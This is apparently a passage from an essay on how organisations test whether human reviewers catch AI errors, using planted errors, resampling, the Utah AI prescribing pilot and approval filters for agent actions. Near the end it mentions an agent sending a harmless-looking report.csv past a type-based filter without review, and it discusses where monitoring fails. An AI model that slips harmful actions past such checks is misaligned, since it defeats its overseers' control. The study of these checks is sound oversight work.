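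Green's first claim may be too sweeping. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County picked out many families whose risk scores were too low, and the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors in dictated notes, so people seem able to oversee some systems under some conditions. But much of Green's point still holds, because few of the policies require those conditions and hardly any require evidence that they exist. Green's second claim is harder to assess, since none of the experiments described here tested whether organisations adopt worse tools because a person will sign off the results.

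Regulators have partly accepted both criticisms. The Dutch authority, citing Green, warns organisations not to leave the responsibility to the reviewer alone. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends analysing the causes of failures instead of "scapegoating". It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. These recommendations don't change who is legally liable.

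Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. It was fair to blame the lawyers who filed invented citations, because they could have looked up the citations in minutes. It would be much less fair to blame a doctor for missing an error if she had no access to the chart, or if most of her colleagues missed the same error under the same conditions. A hospital can test its review step to find out whether most of its doctors miss the error.

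### What software logs can show

Many systems already record how long a reviewer spends on each item and which files she opens. A 400-word discharge letter takes 100 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so a doctor who approves it after ten seconds hasn't read it all. If she never opened the chart, she could have checked the blood-pressure dose only from memory.

Such records are only warning signs, because the letter may have been open on the screen while the doctor answered the phone. Both measures would also become less informative if a manager turned them into targets, because doctors could open charts without reading them.

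The EDPS checklist lists reaction times and override frequency among its suggested measures. The Dutch authority sensibly treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. To measure a catch rate, though, an organisation has to find or create outputs it knows are wrong.

### A test with 200 planted errors

Suppose that a hospital takes 200 discharge letters, puts one error into each and adds them to its doctors' ordinary queue over several months. It also follows 200 letters that independent readers have checked against the charts and found correct. In this invented example, the doctors respond as follows:

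| Letters | Number | Stopped or changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error visible in the letter itself | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Planted error visible only by checking the chart | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Planted omission | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| All planted errors | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Correct letters | 200 | 10 | 5% |

"Changed" means that the doctor corrected the planted error itself or, in a correct letter, changed something that was right.

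The doctors stop wrong letters 12 times as often as correct ones, so their approval is substantive. Allowing for chance, they probably catch between 53% and 67% of such errors and wrongly override between 3% and 9% of correct letters. If another team also stopped 10 of the correct letters (5%) but only 14 of the wrong ones (7%), the difference could easily be chance, so the test would provide no good evidence that this team can tell the letters apart.

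The overall 60% depends on which errors the hospital chose to plant. If half of the AI's real errors were omissions, 40% required the chart to detect and only 10% were visible in the letter, the same doctors would catch about 47% of errors in ordinary work. The rates for each kind of error are therefore more useful than the total. Based on those rates, the hospital should probably give its doctors a medicines checklist, since telling them to read more carefully would do little about the omissions.

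A test of this size can measure a team's catch rate but is too small to measure each member's. If 20 doctors share the 200 planted errors, each sees ten, and a doctor who catches six of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Rereading a sample

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the hospital also needs a sample of ordinary letters. Suppose the doctors review 10,000 of these, approve 9,400 and stop 600. Independent readers then check 500 of the approved letters against the charts and find errors in 15, or 3%, which suggests that about 282 of the 9,400 approved letters are wrong. The readers also check a sample of the stopped letters and find that 35% were wrong, which suggests about 210 of the 600.

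On these figures the doctors caught 210 of about 492 wrong letters, or 43%. The sample of approved letters contained only 15 errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 55%. The estimate is still consistent with the 47% predicted from the planted errors. If rereading had given a catch rate of 15%, the hospital would have had reason to suspect that its planted errors were too obvious or that the doctors had recognised them.

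The independent readers need the chart, and they shouldn't know whether the doctor approved the letter. To find omissions, they should write down what the letter ought to contain before they read it. They will still miss some errors, probably including many that the doctors missed, which will make the doctors look better than they are. At ten minutes a letter, rereading the 500 approved letters would take about 83 hours.

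The EDPS checklist gives auditing 10% of decision logs as an example. The number of letters audited usually matters more than the percentage, since 10% of 200 letters is 20, far too few to find a rare error, and 10% of a million is 100,000, probably more than anyone needs.

### When reviewers recognise the test

Reviewers who notice that errors are unusually common object more often, as the radiologists in the Swedish laboratory experiment probably did. Reviewers would easily notice the hospital's 200 wrong letters in a batch of 400. If the hospital instead mixes them with 10,000 ordinary letters, 5% of which already contain an error, the share of wrong letters rises only to about 7%.

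A doctor may also recognise a test letter because she has never met the patient. The hospital can avoid this by planting errors in letters about her own patients, but the software then has to hold back every test letter and restore the correct version before it is sent. Changing 5 mg to 10 mg leaves no trace in the text, and neither does deleting a sentence about a blood thinner if the rest of the letter doesn't mention the drug.

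Airports have used this approach for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know in advance which bags have one. Whether she reports the threat or misses it, a message then tells her that it was a projection. The airport gets a record of her catch rate during ordinary work, and she gets feedback that real threats are far too rare to provide.

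Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether such records can measure individual screeners in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). They recommend combining data to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find. They also advise accounting for each image's difficulty, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than one lying flat. If the library is small, screeners could learn its pictures and score well on projections without getting better at finding real weapons.

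Regular tests can also improve the review itself, as planted targets did in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. A hospital that tests once and then stops should therefore expect its doctors to do worse afterwards than they did in the test. The Dutch authority recommends repeating these tests, which it calls "mystery shopping". It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm, and mixing cases the algorithm didn't select with those it did.

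Monitoring can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. The Dutch authority describes Polish job centres where the system recorded every correction staff made to an algorithm's output. A trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely made any. A hospital that questions doctors only about the letters they stop gives them the same reason to approve. It would do better to investigate missed errors as well, and to use the results first to improve the review step.

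### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces human review in stages. An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

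Only the approvals for the first 100 patients are a review step in the sense used here, because later reviews happen after the prescription has gone out. Those later reviews can still lead to a correction or reveal a problem that affects other patients. Reviewing afterward may be reasonable for acne creams, which a patient can usually stop using if something goes wrong.

The plan makes most sense if the early reviews show that the AI rarely makes mistakes, but 100 patients are too few to show this with much confidence. If the physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3%, assuming she would have caught every error. If she catches only half, it could be nearly 6%. After 500 prescriptions without a detected error, these upper limits fall to 0.6% and 1.2%.

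These limits depend on the physician's catch rate, which can't be estimated well from the first 100 patients. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, she will see only about three wrong prescriptions. Planting 30 more among the real ones would give a much better estimate. Some topical acne treatments, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the list includes one, a test case could be a patient whose medical record mentions a pregnancy that the AI's summary leaves out. The physician could catch this error only if she sees the record.

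The value of the weekly checks depends on sample size. With 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affects 1% of patients has an 18% chance of appearing in any one week's sample. If a software update raised the rate to 5%, the chance would be 64%. Most weekly samples will therefore show no sign of a rare problem, and the physician may come to expect clean results. Taking a larger sample after every update would help, as would checking all prescriptions for unusual patients, who are more likely to expose a gap in the AI's rules.

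Under the UK's draft guidance, sampling wouldn't count as meaningful human involvement, because most patients would get a prescription that nobody had reviewed. Prescribing also uses health data, so a British version of the later stages would probably need each patient's explicit consent or specific legal grounds.

### Reserving approval for risky actions

An organisation can ask for approval only when an action could do serious harm, instead of sampling at random. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) recommends human oversight of actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, such as large refunds, until developers have more confidence in the agent. The AI Act similarly requires oversight in proportion to the risk.

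Filtering actions before review helps the reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter sends 1,000 to a person, including 80 of the harmful ones. She can spend ten times as long on each action as she could if she reviewed them all. Harmful actions also make up 8% of what she sees instead of 1%, which should make her less likely to miss them.

If she stops 70% of the harmful actions that reach her, she stops 56 of the 100. Her record looks good, but 24 get past her and another 20 never reach her. A person reviewing all 10,000 actions would have to catch more than 56% of the harmful ones to do better, which is unlikely with only a few seconds for each action.

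The arrangement depends on whether the filter can recognise a risky action. A filter that judges each action by its type might let an agent send a file like report.csv, the harmless-looking attachment that Hossain and colleagues describe, without human review. Random checks would seldom reveal such failures, because a sample of 500 from the 9,000 unreviewed actions would contain only about one of the 20 harmful ones. To measure the whole arrangement, the organisation should plant its harmful actions before the filter and count how many take effect.
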